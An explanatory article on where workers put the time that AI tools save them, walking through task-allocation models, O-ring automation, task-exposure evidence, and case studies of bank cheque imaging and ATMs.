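# Where workers put the time that AI saves them, and what their stated reasons can show

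## What it means for AI to free a worker's time

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools such as chatbots and coding assistants can do part of a person's job or help the person do it faster, so the same output takes fewer hours of their time. How the saved time is used matters to employers and workers because it can lead to more output, a different mix of work, an easier day or a shorter one.

A hypothetical office worker on a 40-hour week spends 12 hours writing six reports and the other 28 on email, meetings, invoices and helping new colleagues. Her employer gives her an AI tool that drafts reports from the firm's own figures, and the same six reports now take her 10 hours. The tool has saved her two hours, or 5% of her week. That is a realistic saving for a chatbot. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, St. Louis Fed, 2025) works through an example of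 a 40-hour week with a saving of about the same size.

Those two hours are her freed time, the hours she no longer needs to produce the same output as before. Because this definition compares the time needed for the same output, the tool has also freed time for her if she keeps writing reports for 12 hours and finishes seven, even though no hour of her week looks empty.

### Where the two hours can go

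She could use the two hours she saves each week to write more reports. Each one now takes 100 minutes instead of 120, so she would have time for a little over one extra report, if there is demand for it.

She could also spend the time on work she already had, such as the invoices. Economists call this task reallocation, a change in how a worker divides her hours among tasks.

Or the AI itself may create work for her. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a study of AI chatbots in 11 Danish occupations, group such new tasks into generating content, overseeing what the AI produces and integrating the tools into the workplace. This destination needs some care with the accounting. If the drafts contain errors, and she has to check them to get six sound reports, then the checking is part of the cost of the reports, and the tool has saved her only what is left after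 it. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, write a worker's efficiency at a task, once she uses AI, as

(1 + α)τ − κ

where τ is her efficiency before, α is the boost from the tool and κ is what prompting, checking and coordination take back. The office worker used to write half a report an hour. Suppose the tool alone would lift that by 40%, to 0.7, and the prompting and checking cost her 0.1. She ends at 0.6 reports an hour, which is six reports in 10 hours. Had κ been larger than ατ, the tool would have cost her time.

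Writing the office's rules for AI use is different, because the six reports do not depend on it. The hours she spends on it are freed time put to a new task. A study that does not separate new tasks from work the reports require can count the same hour of checking both as time saved and as time spent on a new task.

The two hours might also turn into on-the-job leisure, which is paid time at work that she does not spend working. Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh (2015), in *Non-Work at Work, Unemployment and Labor Productivity*, measure something close to this with American time diaries by subtracting the time people report working from the time they report being at the workplace. The remainder includes eating, chatting and surfing the web. A slower pace is harder to classify, because if she lets the reports stretch back out to 12 relaxed hours, a diary will show 12 hours of work even though her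 day has become easier. Suh and Oh also have this relief in mind when they describe leisure at work as a fall in the intensity of the work.

Finally, she could go home at three on Friday instead of five. She would lose no pay on a fixed salary, but 5% of her pay on an hourly wage. Her employer could instead take the saved hours, since 20 such workers free 40 hours a week, the equivalent of one full-time job. The size of the saving doesn't determine whether the employer does so. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organisations, first calculates the labour that a comparable workload requires and leaves open whether the organisation cuts staff, takes on more projects or moves people elsewhere.

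The table shows her week if all the freed time goes to a single destination. For simplicity, it assumes she took no leisure at work before.

| Where the two hours go | Reports (hours) | Other existing tasks (hours) | New AI tasks (hours) | Leisure at work (hours) | Total at work (hours) | Reports written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 12 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| More of the same task | 12 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 7.2 |
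| Other existing tasks | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| New tasks from the AI | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| On-the-job leisure | 10 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| Shorter hours | 10 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 6 |

A researcher who looks only at how the worker spends her hours cannot tell "more of the same task" from a week without the tool, and one who counts only her reports cannot tell the last four rows apart.

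### Tasks, jobs and what the machine does

A task is a unit of work with its own output, such as answering email, and a job is a bundle of tasks that can change. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) treats the boundary of a job as a trade-off, because dividing work more finely lets people specialise but requires someone to fit the pieces back together. Even when the boundary is fixed, workers usually have some freedom in how they divide their effort among tasks, and task reallocation depends on that freedom. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, give the example of a lawyer, who can split her effort between legal research, drafting and talking to clients in different proportions and still meet the requirements of the job.

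Automation means that a machine does a task, or part of one, that the worker used to do, while augmentation means that it makes her faster or better at a task she still does. Which term applies depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides a data scientist's job into five steps: defining the business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting the report and presenting it. Suppose the data scientist asks an AI for a draft report, and the AI finds the data and runs the analysis along the way. The data scientist checks only the draft. In the paper's terms, the AI has automated the data and analysis steps, because nobody reviews its output from them, and augmented the drafting step, because a person checks the result. Someone who treats these three steps as one task called "reporting" would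 call all of it augmentation. Much the same is true of the office worker if the tool pulls the figures without her and she then edits the prose.

In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) warn against calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting." In their example, a better drill makes a worker more productive only at drilling, and it can lower her pay if customers do not want many more holes. New tasks for workers, by contrast, always raise wages in their framework. So when a tool "helps" a worker, it matters whether it speeds up her existing tasks or creates new ones.

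The idea of freed time is also useful only while a worker's job stays the same, because it compares her hours in that job before and after AI. Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which the firm takes its jobs as given and decides only where to use AI, from a long run, in which it also redesigns the jobs. Once the employer has merged the office worker's job with somebody else's, "the same output as before" has no clear meaning for her, and neither does the claim that AI freed two hours of her time.

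### Higher value by which measure

Workers often say that automation would free them for higher-value work. "Higher-value" can mean that the work is worth more to the firm, pays the worker more, or is more fulfilling to the worker, and the same hour can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

An hour's value to the firm is the output added by one more hour of a task, which may be far less than the average hour adds. Koren and colleagues express this as a "shadow price", the gain in output from being able to do slightly more of a task with everything else unchanged. Meetings may be vital to the office worker's job, but a ninth hour of them may add nothing.

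Pay, by contrast, does not immediately depend on how workers use the saved time, at least if they are salaried. The office worker earns the same this week whether she spends her two hours on invoices or a long lunch. Her pay changes only later, if at all, through a raise, a promotion or a change of occupation.

Workers judge for themselves whether a task is fulfilling. Suh and Oh asked respondents whether each task gave "personal fulfillment or a sense of achievement", to track whether AI was replacing drudgery or the parts of the job people liked.

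Suppose the office worker spends her two hours chasing overdue invoices. The firm gets its money sooner, but she dislikes the work and her salary does not change. If she trains a new colleague instead, she may enjoy it, but the training won't show in her own output that month. The tool could also make her job more productive but worse, for instance if it takes over the writing she liked and the freed hours go to paperwork. Humlum and Vestergaard raise the possibility that workers value using a chatbot as a perk in itself, which would make them better off with no change in pay. Testing a claim about higher-value work therefore requires first choosing a measure of value.

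### How much, where to and who decides

How much time a tool saves, where that time goes and who decides where it goes are three questions that need separate answers, though people often confuse them.

Bick, Blandin and Deming measure how much time AI frees by asking people who had used generative AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to complete the same amount of work without it. This question holds output fixed, as the definition of freed time requires. However, respondents had to imagine a week that did not happen, and they were not asked what they did with the hours they saved.

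Humlum and Vestergaard ask workers what they expect to do when a chatbot speeds up a task, and offer four answers: more of the same work, other work, extra breaks or more leisure. Expectations are weaker evidence than reports of what workers actually did. A separate question about workload covers the new tasks that AI creates. There is no option for a shorter working day, so a respondent who goes home early would have to choose leisure.

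The worker may decide what to do with the saved time. The office worker has weekly deadlines and nobody watching her screen, so she has a good deal of say, and more if her manager does not know how fast the tool is. The St. Louis Fed economists point out that people who finish sooner without their employer's knowledge may take the saved time as leisure at work. A manager who knows how fast the tool is can raise the target to seven reports. In some jobs, neither the worker nor the manager chooses at the time. When a call-centre agent finishes a call early, the next caller in the queue takes up the time.

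*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), a study of AI use in 35 European countries, treats workers' discretion over how they divide their time and structure their tasks as something that differs from job to job and affects whether they can experiment with new tools at all. Workers and employers may also want different things. Burda and colleagues note that idle time can be loafing, but that a firm may also tolerate it during a slump because laying people off and replacing them later is expensive.

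Economic models differ in their assumptions about who decides how freed time is used and what the decision-maker values, sometimes with little discussion. Koren and colleagues assume a worker who maximises output and so doesn't use freed time for leisure. Suh and Oh assume a worker who also values leisure and fulfilment, while in Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm that wants to keep its costs down makes the decision. These assumptions partly determine what each model predicts about freed time. Interviews need the same care, because a call-centre agent may explain why she "chose" to take more calls when she had no choice.

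### What each kind of evidence observes

An economic model shows what would follow from assumptions about tasks, prices and preferences, and contains no observations. A case study follows one workplace closely, and a randomised trial gives a tool to randomly chosen workers and compares them with the rest. Work records are software logs of emails, code changes or calls, so they miss whatever happens away from the software. Time diaries cover the whole day, including leisure, which is why *AI and the Extended Workday* uses them to study how long people work. But as Burda and colleagues admit, people forget things like two minutes spent on social media. Surveys collect self-reports, which are workers' own accounts of their time, output or motives. A stated reason is a self-report in which a person gives an explanation, or picks one from a list, when asked why they chose or want something.

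Most of the published studies cover the chatbots and assistants of 2023 to 2025, which help with a task while the worker is working on it. The AI agents of late 2026 carry out long series of steps on their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates a task by how long a human expert would need to do it. By that measure, the leading model of January 2026 completed software tasks of about five hours around half the time, and the next version reached roughly 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR published its newest measurements in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. They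 remain weaker at tasks where success is hard to check, such as choosing a new direction for research, as Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*.

The time a worker saves with such an agent can go to the same five destinations, but it may come in longer blocks. An assistant might save her five minutes at a time, 24 times a week, and five minutes is too short for much besides answering another email or fetching a coffee. An agent that does a whole week's analysis for her frees enough time at once for another project, but it also leaves her with a much larger piece of work to check.

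## What economic models predict about freed time

If an AI agent saves an analyst a day, she could run another analysis or spend the time with clients. In most economic models, her best choice depends on how well one task's output can replace the other's. If a client will accept a second analysis in place of a meeting, faster analysis should lead to more analysis. If an analysis is useless until someone explains it to the client, part of the saved day has to go to meetings.

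### How one worker splits her hours between two tasks

The simplest version has one worker, H hours and two tasks. She spends h1 hours on task 1 and h2 hours on task 2. Her speeds are a1 and a2, so she produces a1h1 units of the first task's output and a2h2 units of the second's. A standard formula combines them into one total:

Y = [α(a1h1)^ρ + (1 − α)(a2h2)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of task 1 in the total, and ρ sets how easily one task's output can replace the other's. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures the same thing and is easier to interpret. At σ = 0, the tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As σ rises, she can more easily make up for less of one with more of the other.

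If an extra hour on task 1 added more to Y than an extra hour on task 2, she could gain by moving an hour across. At the best split, the last hour on each task therefore adds the same amount. Differentiating Y with respect to h1 and h2, setting the two results equal and cancelling the common terms gives

α × a1^ρ × h1^(ρ−1) = (1 − α) × a2^ρ × h2^(ρ−1)

which rearranges to

h1/h2 = (α/(1 − α))^σ × (a1/a2)^(σ−1)

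If she works 40 hours a week, the tasks have equal weights (α = 1/2), and she produces one unit an hour on both, she spends 20 hours on each. When AI doubles her speed on task 1, the 20 units she used to make there take 10 hours, so the tool frees 10 hours. The formula for the best split then simplifies to h1/h2 = 2^(σ−1).

| σ | Hours on task 1 | Hours on task 2 | What happens to the 10 saved hours | Rise in total output |
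|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 3.3 stay on task 1 and 6.7 move to task 2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 6.6 stay on task 1 and 3.4 move to task 2 | 37% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | All 10 stay on task 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 26.7 | 13.3 | All 10 stay on task 1, and 6.7 more hours leave task 2 | 50% |

When σ = 0, each unit of task 1 needs a matching unit of task 2. A matched pair used to take her two hours and now takes one and a half, so she can complete 26.7 pairs in 40 hours. If she had moved all 10 saved hours to task 2, she would have had 30 units of task 2 but only 20 of task 1, and her output would have stayed at 20 pairs.

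At σ = 0.5 the tasks are still complements, but less strictly, and the worker puts most of the time saved on task 1 back into task 1. At σ = 1 she divides her time as she did before she had the tool, although she produces twice as much of task 1's output. At σ = 2 she moves time away from the task the tool cannot do. For example, if a written analysis is a good substitute for a meeting, a worker who can write analyses twice as fast should hold fewer meetings.

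The saved time never goes entirely to the other task in these cases. Hours on task 1 can range from 13.3 to 40, depending on σ, so a single before-and-after comparison within that range can't refute the formula. If her hours on task 1 fell to 10 while she still worked 40, no value of σ would fit, and something other than the best mix of outputs must have determined how she split her week. A stricter test would estimate σ from her response to one tool and use it to predict her response to the next.

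The split also depends on how much of the week the faster task took up. The office worker who saved two hours on her reports had spent 12 of her 40 hours on them. With fixed proportions, she would put about half an hour of the saving back into reports and an hour and a half into everything else.

### Why a freed hour need not be worth more than any other

Before the worker had the tool, her last hour on either task added 0.5 units to her total. With the tool, in the σ = 1 case, it adds about 0.71. AI has made all of her hours more valuable, but an hour it saved is worth no more than any other.

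A worker who could choose how to divide her time would already have moved hours from drafting to client work until another hour with clients was worth no more than the drafting it replaced. This is a problem for the idea that automation frees people for higher-value work. Client work can still be worth far more on average, since the first few hours may win the contract.

Moving time can therefore produce a large gain only if something, such as compulsory paperwork, stopped her from moving it before. Suppose a rule requires the worker to produce 30 units of paperwork a week, which takes her 30 hours and leaves 10 for clients, and σ = 1 as before. Her last hour of paperwork adds about 0.29 units to the total, while another hour with clients would add about 0.85, so she would switch if the rule allowed it. If a tool lets her finish the same paperwork in 29 hours, she can spend the saved hour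 with clients and gain about 0.85 units, compared with about 0.5 for an hour saved in the 20/20 week.

Besides rules, a worker's schedule and preferences can be obstacles. Her spare time may have come only in short gaps between meetings, until an AI agent freed a whole day at once. She may also have divided her time according to what she liked rather than what the firm needed. In that case, the last hour on each task is worth the same to her, but some of those hours are worth more to the firm than others.

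So when a worker expects to move to more valuable work, it helps to know what kept her from it before. The equal-value argument would be weakened if employers could raise output a lot without any new tool, just by reassigning the hours of workers who had been free to choose, because that would mean the workers had been choosing badly, at least by the employer's measure.

### When every task has to go well

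In some jobs, one badly done task spoils the whole output. Kremer (1993) modelled this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together. If a product needs ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the product comes out right about 60% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, it comes out right about 90% of the time.

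Autor (2015) applied the idea to automation. In a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, he argued that higher productivity in some tasks will "almost necessarily increase the economic value of the remaining tasks". Two tasks are complements when doing more of one raises the value of doing the other, but that alone does not determine whether the worker's time will move to the remaining tasks. In the two-task example with σ = 2, before she moves any hours, an extra hour on task 2 is worth 0.60 units, up from 0.50, as Autor's claim implies. But an extra hour on task 1 is now worth 0.85, so she moves time to task 1. With σ = 0.5, the extra hour is worth 0.89 on task 2 and 0.44 on task 1, so she moves time to task 2.

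Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. The newsletter essay by aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the steps. Each of n tasks gets an equal share of the worker's h hours, and its quality is a times the hours it gets. A machine then takes over k of the tasks and does them at a fixed quality θ. The worker spreads all her hours over the n − k tasks that are left, so each of them gets more attention. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Output rises if

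θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n−k) > (ah/n)^n

A worker with four tasks and 40 hours spends 10 hours on each task at first. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends 13.3 hours on each of the other three, and their quality rises by a third. If the machine does its task as well as the worker did, output is 2.37 times what it was, because the three improvements multiply. In this example, output still rises if the machine does the task worse, as long as its quality is above about 42% of the worker's.

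An increase that large requires quality to grow in proportion to time, without limit, which is hard to believe of most work. A lawyer who spends a third more time checking a contract does not make it a third better if she had already found nearly every error. In the version with success rates, a step that already goes right 99% of the time can barely improve. The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size, but it would also be wrong for a job in which people had more time for the remaining tasks and did them no better.

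The model also distinguishes tools that speed up a task from tools that take it over completely. It multiplies task qualities together, which has the same effect on the best split of time as σ = 1. So if a tool only doubles a worker's speed on one task, she should keep spending the same time on it. If a machine takes over the task completely, all the hours she spent on it go to her other tasks. A study that groups an AI drafting assistant with a fully automatic billing system could therefore find almost any pattern of reallocation, depending on the mix of tools.

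In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans uses the focus mechanism to interpret a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could then spend the day on strategy. Gans notes that there could also be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

Freed time may also come in jumps. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the payoff from automating the next, so a firm may adopt nothing for a while and then several tools at once, even if the machines improve steadily. A worker might therefore go from saving no time to saving a lot in one reorganisation.

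### When AI affects only some of the tasks

Two jobs can have the same average exposure to AI and still leave their workers with very different choices. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compares a chatbot that can handle most of a customer service agent's work with a system that files expense reports. The agent has few other tasks to turn to, while the person who used to file expenses has plenty.

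In their model, each task can use the worker's time or software specific to that task, and AI makes the software cheaper. Write ε for the fall in the software's price for a given task and m for the average fall across the whole job. The change in the hours a worker spends on the task is then approximately

change in log hours = (η/β) × (ε − m)

where β measures how fast extra effort on a task runs into diminishing returns, and η is negative if software replaces labour within a task more easily than one task replaces another. Hours leave the tasks where AI has advanced more than the job's average and go to those where it has advanced less.

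Hampole and colleagues describe a job's exposure to AI with two numbers: the average across its tasks, and the concentration, which is the variance around that average. They use both because the average alone doesn't determine whether workers move time between tasks. In a job with two equally important tasks, if software for both becomes 20% cheaper, workers don't move any hours, because neither task differs from the average. If software for one becomes 40% cheaper and the other sees no change, the average is still 20%, but workers move time from the first task to the second. In the model, a higher average usually lowers the firm's demand for the occupation. At a given average, higher concentration raises demand, because workers can move their time to tasks where it is useful.

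They tested this on publicly listed American companies from 2014 to 2023. To learn what each firm used AI for, they searched the online résumés of the staff who built its AI systems and extracted about a million uses. They matched these uses to about 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and counted a task as exposed to a use if the two texts were similar enough. Finally, they checked which skills the firms asked for in later job adverts.

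When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, demand for its related skills fell by about 2% over five years relative to other tasks in the same occupation at the same firm. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Hampole and colleagues estimated a 4.5% fall using a different method. Both versions found a fall, but the change in its size is a reason not to rely on either number.

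Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and growing firms may choose differently from shrinking ones. To account for this when estimating the effect on employment, the paper uses firms' past hiring patterns. Some firms had long recruited from universities whose graduates later went into AI, which made AI staff easier for them to find. The comparison suggests that a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure cuts its employment within a firm by about 14.5% over five years, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of exposure raises it by about 7.5%. Firms that adopted more AI also grew faster, which offset much of the loss.

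Both results have the signs the model predicts. The model would have failed if firms had asked for more of the exposed skills, or if concentration had made no difference once the average was held constant. But the test does not measure how anyone spends their hours. A job advert describes what a firm wants from its next recruit, who may spend the week differently, and employment can rise for reasons unrelated to how people divide their time. Most of the AI in the data, such as systems that forecast sales or detect fraud, also predates chatbots.

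Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report newer evidence from US labour market data. Since large language models arrived, workers with high exposure to AI have changed jobs less often relative to other workers, and changed activities within the same job more often. This fits a model in which people rearrange their work before leaving their jobs, though they could equally be moving towards AI-related activities or away from them.

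### Whose skills the remaining tasks need

Even if the freed hours go to a job's remaining tasks, the job can pay more or less than it did before. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that pay depends on whether machines take the tasks that need training or the ones that almost anybody could do. In their model, a worker must be able to do every task in her occupation that machines don't do, and she divides her time equally among those tasks. If machines take four of a job's ten tasks, each remaining task goes from 10% of her time to about 17%.

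Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which needs specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept counting and stocking. The model predicts that accounting clerks' pay should rise and their numbers fall, because fewer people can do the remaining work. It predicts the reverse for inventory clerks.

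| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. Pay rose and employment fell where the tasks that disappeared needed less expertise than the rest of the job, while pay fell and employment rose where they needed more. The theory would have been wrong if occupations that lost their expert tasks had become better paid and harder to enter. They acknowledge that another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks is that firms needed fewer of them once each clerk could do more.

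Judged by pay, computers freed accounting clerks for higher-value work but inventory clerks for lower-value work. Inventory clerks who spent less time on calculations did not necessarily have more valuable work to do instead.

These are averages for occupations, and the clerks of 2018 were mostly different people from the clerks of 1980. Whether an individual worker gains from automation depends on what she is good at, as Freund and Mann (2025) show in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. In their model, when a machine takes over a task, time on all the other tasks in the job rises proportionately. Someone who spends 50% of her time on records, 30% on customers and 20% on coordination would spend 60% on customers and 40% on coordination once the records were fully automated. She loses her advantage if she took the job because she was unusually fast with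 records, but she gains if she was slow with records and good with customers, because she now does more of what she does well.

Freund and Mann estimate people's skills from job histories in a long-running survey of Americans and then simulate automation by large language models. In highly exposed office jobs, people who specialise in processing information leave and take pay cuts. Those who are better at customer service and coordination stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who join these occupations from elsewhere, because the task that had kept them out is gone. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now hold the jobs.

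The result comes from a simulation, not from observing workers after AI arrived. It would not hold if record specialists did as well as their colleagues after record-keeping was automated, or if freed time regularly went to one favoured task instead of being spread proportionally across all the remaining tasks. The second seems quite likely, because a manager who saves ten hours of her assistant's time probably has a particular use for them in mind.

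### New tasks

All of these models start from a fixed list of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), whose framework Gans summarises, add new tasks. They call it displacement when machines take over work that people did, and reinstatement when innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. If a third task with equal weight were added to the two-task example, the new task would take a third of the worker's week at σ = 1. That time would come from both old tasks, including the one AI had not affected.

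New tasks have mattered a good deal over the long run. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970, and attributes the higher pay in such work to the scarce expertise it requires. These findings do not show how soon new tasks appear or whether they go to the workers whose time AI frees, so surveys such as Humlum and Vestergaard's in Denmark ask workers about new tasks directly.

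The framework is hard to refute as a whole because it allows either displacement or reinstatement to outweigh the other. The narrower claim that new tasks should raise demand for the workers who can do them is easier to test. If an occupation kept gaining tasks that only people could do, but the firms adding those tasks neither hired more workers nor paid them more, that would count against the claim.

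### Tasks that someone measures, and tasks that people enjoy

So far the worker has tried to maximise output, but real workers also respond to what their employers reward. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a job in which the employer can measure one task but not another, and more effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the worker. A bonus for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary with no bonus.

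Suppose the office worker gets a bonus for every report, and nobody tracks the time she spends training a new colleague. She will probably spend her two saved hours on reports, even if the training is worth more to the firm. The model would be wrong about her if she spent those hours on training without some other reason, such as enjoying it.

*Automation Enables Specialization* reports field evidence for the assumption about effort. In the experiment, supermarket cashiers rotated between their normal job, in which they scanned the shopping and collected payment, and one in which they only scanned. In the normal job, cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments, as one would expect if effort on one task made the other harder. When they no longer had to collect payments, their scanning productivity rose by more than 10%. Taking away a task may therefore leave people with more energy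 for the next one, as well as more time. But scanning is simple and repetitive, so the result may not carry over to legal research.

Enjoyment, like a bonus, can lead workers to spend more time on a task. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models workers who put unpaid time into tasks they like. An employer can pay for a minimum number of hours on each task, but cannot stop workers from adding more to their favourites. Two jobs with the same payroll can then differ in hours worked and in the mix of tasks. The model also gives employers a reason to automate enjoyable tasks, because doing so keeps workers from spending too long on them. Those workers would lose the part of the job they like and have more time for the rest.

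### When demand grows and when it doesn't

More output is only useful if someone wants it. In an example from aleximas, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want ten calculators, one worker can make them all and the other nine lose their jobs. Whether that happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If productivity rises by a factor g, the price falls in proportion, and demand has a price elasticity of δ, the labour that the firm needs changes by a factor of

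g^(δ−1)

With δ = 0.5, a 90% price cut raises sales from 10 calculators to only about 32, and the firm needs three or four workers. With δ = 2, it sells 1,000 and needs 100. The exponent has the same form as in the time-split formula, so labour moves towards the faster task if σ is above one and towards the more productive industry if δ is above one. Bank tellers after the introduction of cash machines are a well-known case in which demand and reorganisation acted together. An industry would contradict this account if it needed more labour after a productivity gain even though its customers barely responded to lower prices and nothing else had raised demand.

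In the opposite case, the worker in the two-task example has a quota and only has to produce the same total as before. She can do it in 30 hours when σ = 0 and in about 27 when σ = 2. The formula for splitting time between tasks doesn't predict how she will use the remaining 10 to 13 hours. That depends on how much she values leisure, which Suh and Oh's model of Korean workers includes, and on how much say she has over those hours.

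A quota on the automated task alone has a different effect. If the firm needs exactly 20 units of task 1 and can always use more of task 2, all 10 saved hours go to task 2. This is the only version of the example in which the common answer, that automation would free people for their other work, is fully correct. It realistically describes much office administration, since a trip needs only one expense report and an invoice needs to go out only once. For tasks like writing code or analysing data, where somebody usually wants more done, the models give much less reason to expect the saved time to go elsewhere.

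## Case studies of single workplaces

Real workplaces are messier than most of the models above, in which a single decision-maker finds the best way to divide the hours. At a large American bank in the 1990s, managers on two floors of the same building got the same technology and organised the remaining work in opposite ways.

### Cheque imaging on two floors of a bank

In *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), Autor, Levy and Murnane studied a bank they call Cabot Bank, a pseudonym. Over 15 months they held 25 interviews with clerks, supervisors and managers, watched each department work for about ten hours, and collected the bank's records of productivity and pay.

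The downstairs department processed 2.8 million deposited cheques a day. Before 1994, a "proof machine operator" took a bundle of cheques, removed the staples, typed in each amount, checked the total against the deposit slip and tracked down any errors. That year the bank began photographing every cheque and using software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of them. People still had to remove the staples, type in the amounts the software could not read, and find the errors.

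The bank followed a template from the equipment's vendor and gave each of these tasks to a different worker.

| Task, all done by the proof machine operator in 1988 | Who did it in 1998 | Hourly pay in 1998 | Workers per million cheques in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing staples and turning cheques the same way | Cheque preparer | $9.51 | 16 |
| Typing in clearly written amounts | Computer | – | – |
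| Typing in badly written amounts | Keyer | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy | 15 |
| Finding errors in the totals | Image balancer | $11.00 | 22 |

The operators had earned $10.03 an hour, adjusted for inflation. Most retrained as image balancers, a job that involved solving problems instead of typing and paid about 10% more. The workers who removed staples earned less than the operators had. The best keyers made $13.50 an hour with their bonus, but the software was improving and the bank already needed fewer keyers for each million cheques.

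The department used 67 workers per million cheques in 1988 and 53 in 1998. At the old rate, the 1998 volume would have required about 188 people, but the bank used 148. It laid nobody off because it had been buying other banks, which gave it more cheques to process. In effect, the freed time went into processing more cheques, and the bank gained by avoiding about 40 hires.

Upstairs, another department dealt with "exceptions", such as overdrafts, requests to stop a payment and large cheques whose signatures needed checking. Each clerk handled one kind of exception and spent much of the day searching a box for the right piece of paper. If a customer wrote a cheque without enough money in the account and then tried to stop it, several clerks might work on the same cheque without knowing about each other. About 30% of the staff left every year.

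The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what irritated them, and the clerks wanted to divide the work by customer account, so that one person would deal with every problem on an account. The bank agreed and gave each clerk 80 hours of training.

The bank started reorganising the department before the cheque images were available upstairs. In 1994 the department had 650 workers for 65,000 exceptions a day. By the end of 1995, when the jobs had been reorganised but staff were still working on paper, it needed 530. A year after the images arrived, it needed 470. Autor and colleagues therefore credit the reorganisation with two-thirds of the gain and the technology with one-third.

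The division of job losses between reorganisation and imaging is less clear than it looks. Managers said that the bank had not considered reorganising in the late 1980s, when it was busy absorbing other banks. The prospect of imaging may have made reorganising worthwhile, in which case some of the first 120 jobs also disappeared because of the technology.

The early gain also bears on the argument that a freed hour is worth no more than any other. The bank cut the labour it needed by 18% by regrouping tasks, without any new tool, so its clerks' hours had clearly not been put to their best use. But the clerks had never been free to choose how to use those hours, because their narrow jobs restricted them as the compulsory paperwork did in the earlier example. Removing that restriction produced the gain.

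"Higher-value work" is a fair description of what the remaining clerks did, by the bank's measure and probably by their own. Their pay also rose, from $10.64 an hour to $13.50 after inflation, but these figures overstate the raise because the first covers only the lower-classified 80% of the staff, and by 1998 managers had also begun to recruit college graduates. The bank took most of the freed time by eliminating 180 positions, nearly all of which had belonged to people with only a high school education. It avoided layoffs because so many people left each year.

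Autor and colleagues tried to explain why the two floors went in opposite directions. They suspect that operators downstairs had done everything themselves because passing paper from desk to desk was expensive. Once an image could appear on any screen, the bank could split the job cheaply. Upstairs, the exceptions on one account affected each other, and a clerk who saw all of them made fewer mistakes. Customer service also mattered more there.

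These explanations make both choices look sensible, but neither was inevitable. A manager at Cabot said that some other banks had introduced imaging but kept their exceptions clerks specialised. Those banks would have put the time saved on hunting for paper into more of the same narrow work.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cash machines took over the most routine part of a bank teller's job, handing out money. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen argues that such technology moves workers into new jobs rather than replacing them entirely. He pieced together the numbers of machines and tellers from scattered sources. As the machines spread, the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly, according to the summary in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015).

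Some of the freed time went to other tasks. Bessen explains that handling cash became less important to the job and dealing with people became more important, because tellers who knew their customers could help sell them the bank's more profitable services. This was higher-value work by the bank's measure, but the change in the skills the job needed does not show how many hours tellers spent on it.

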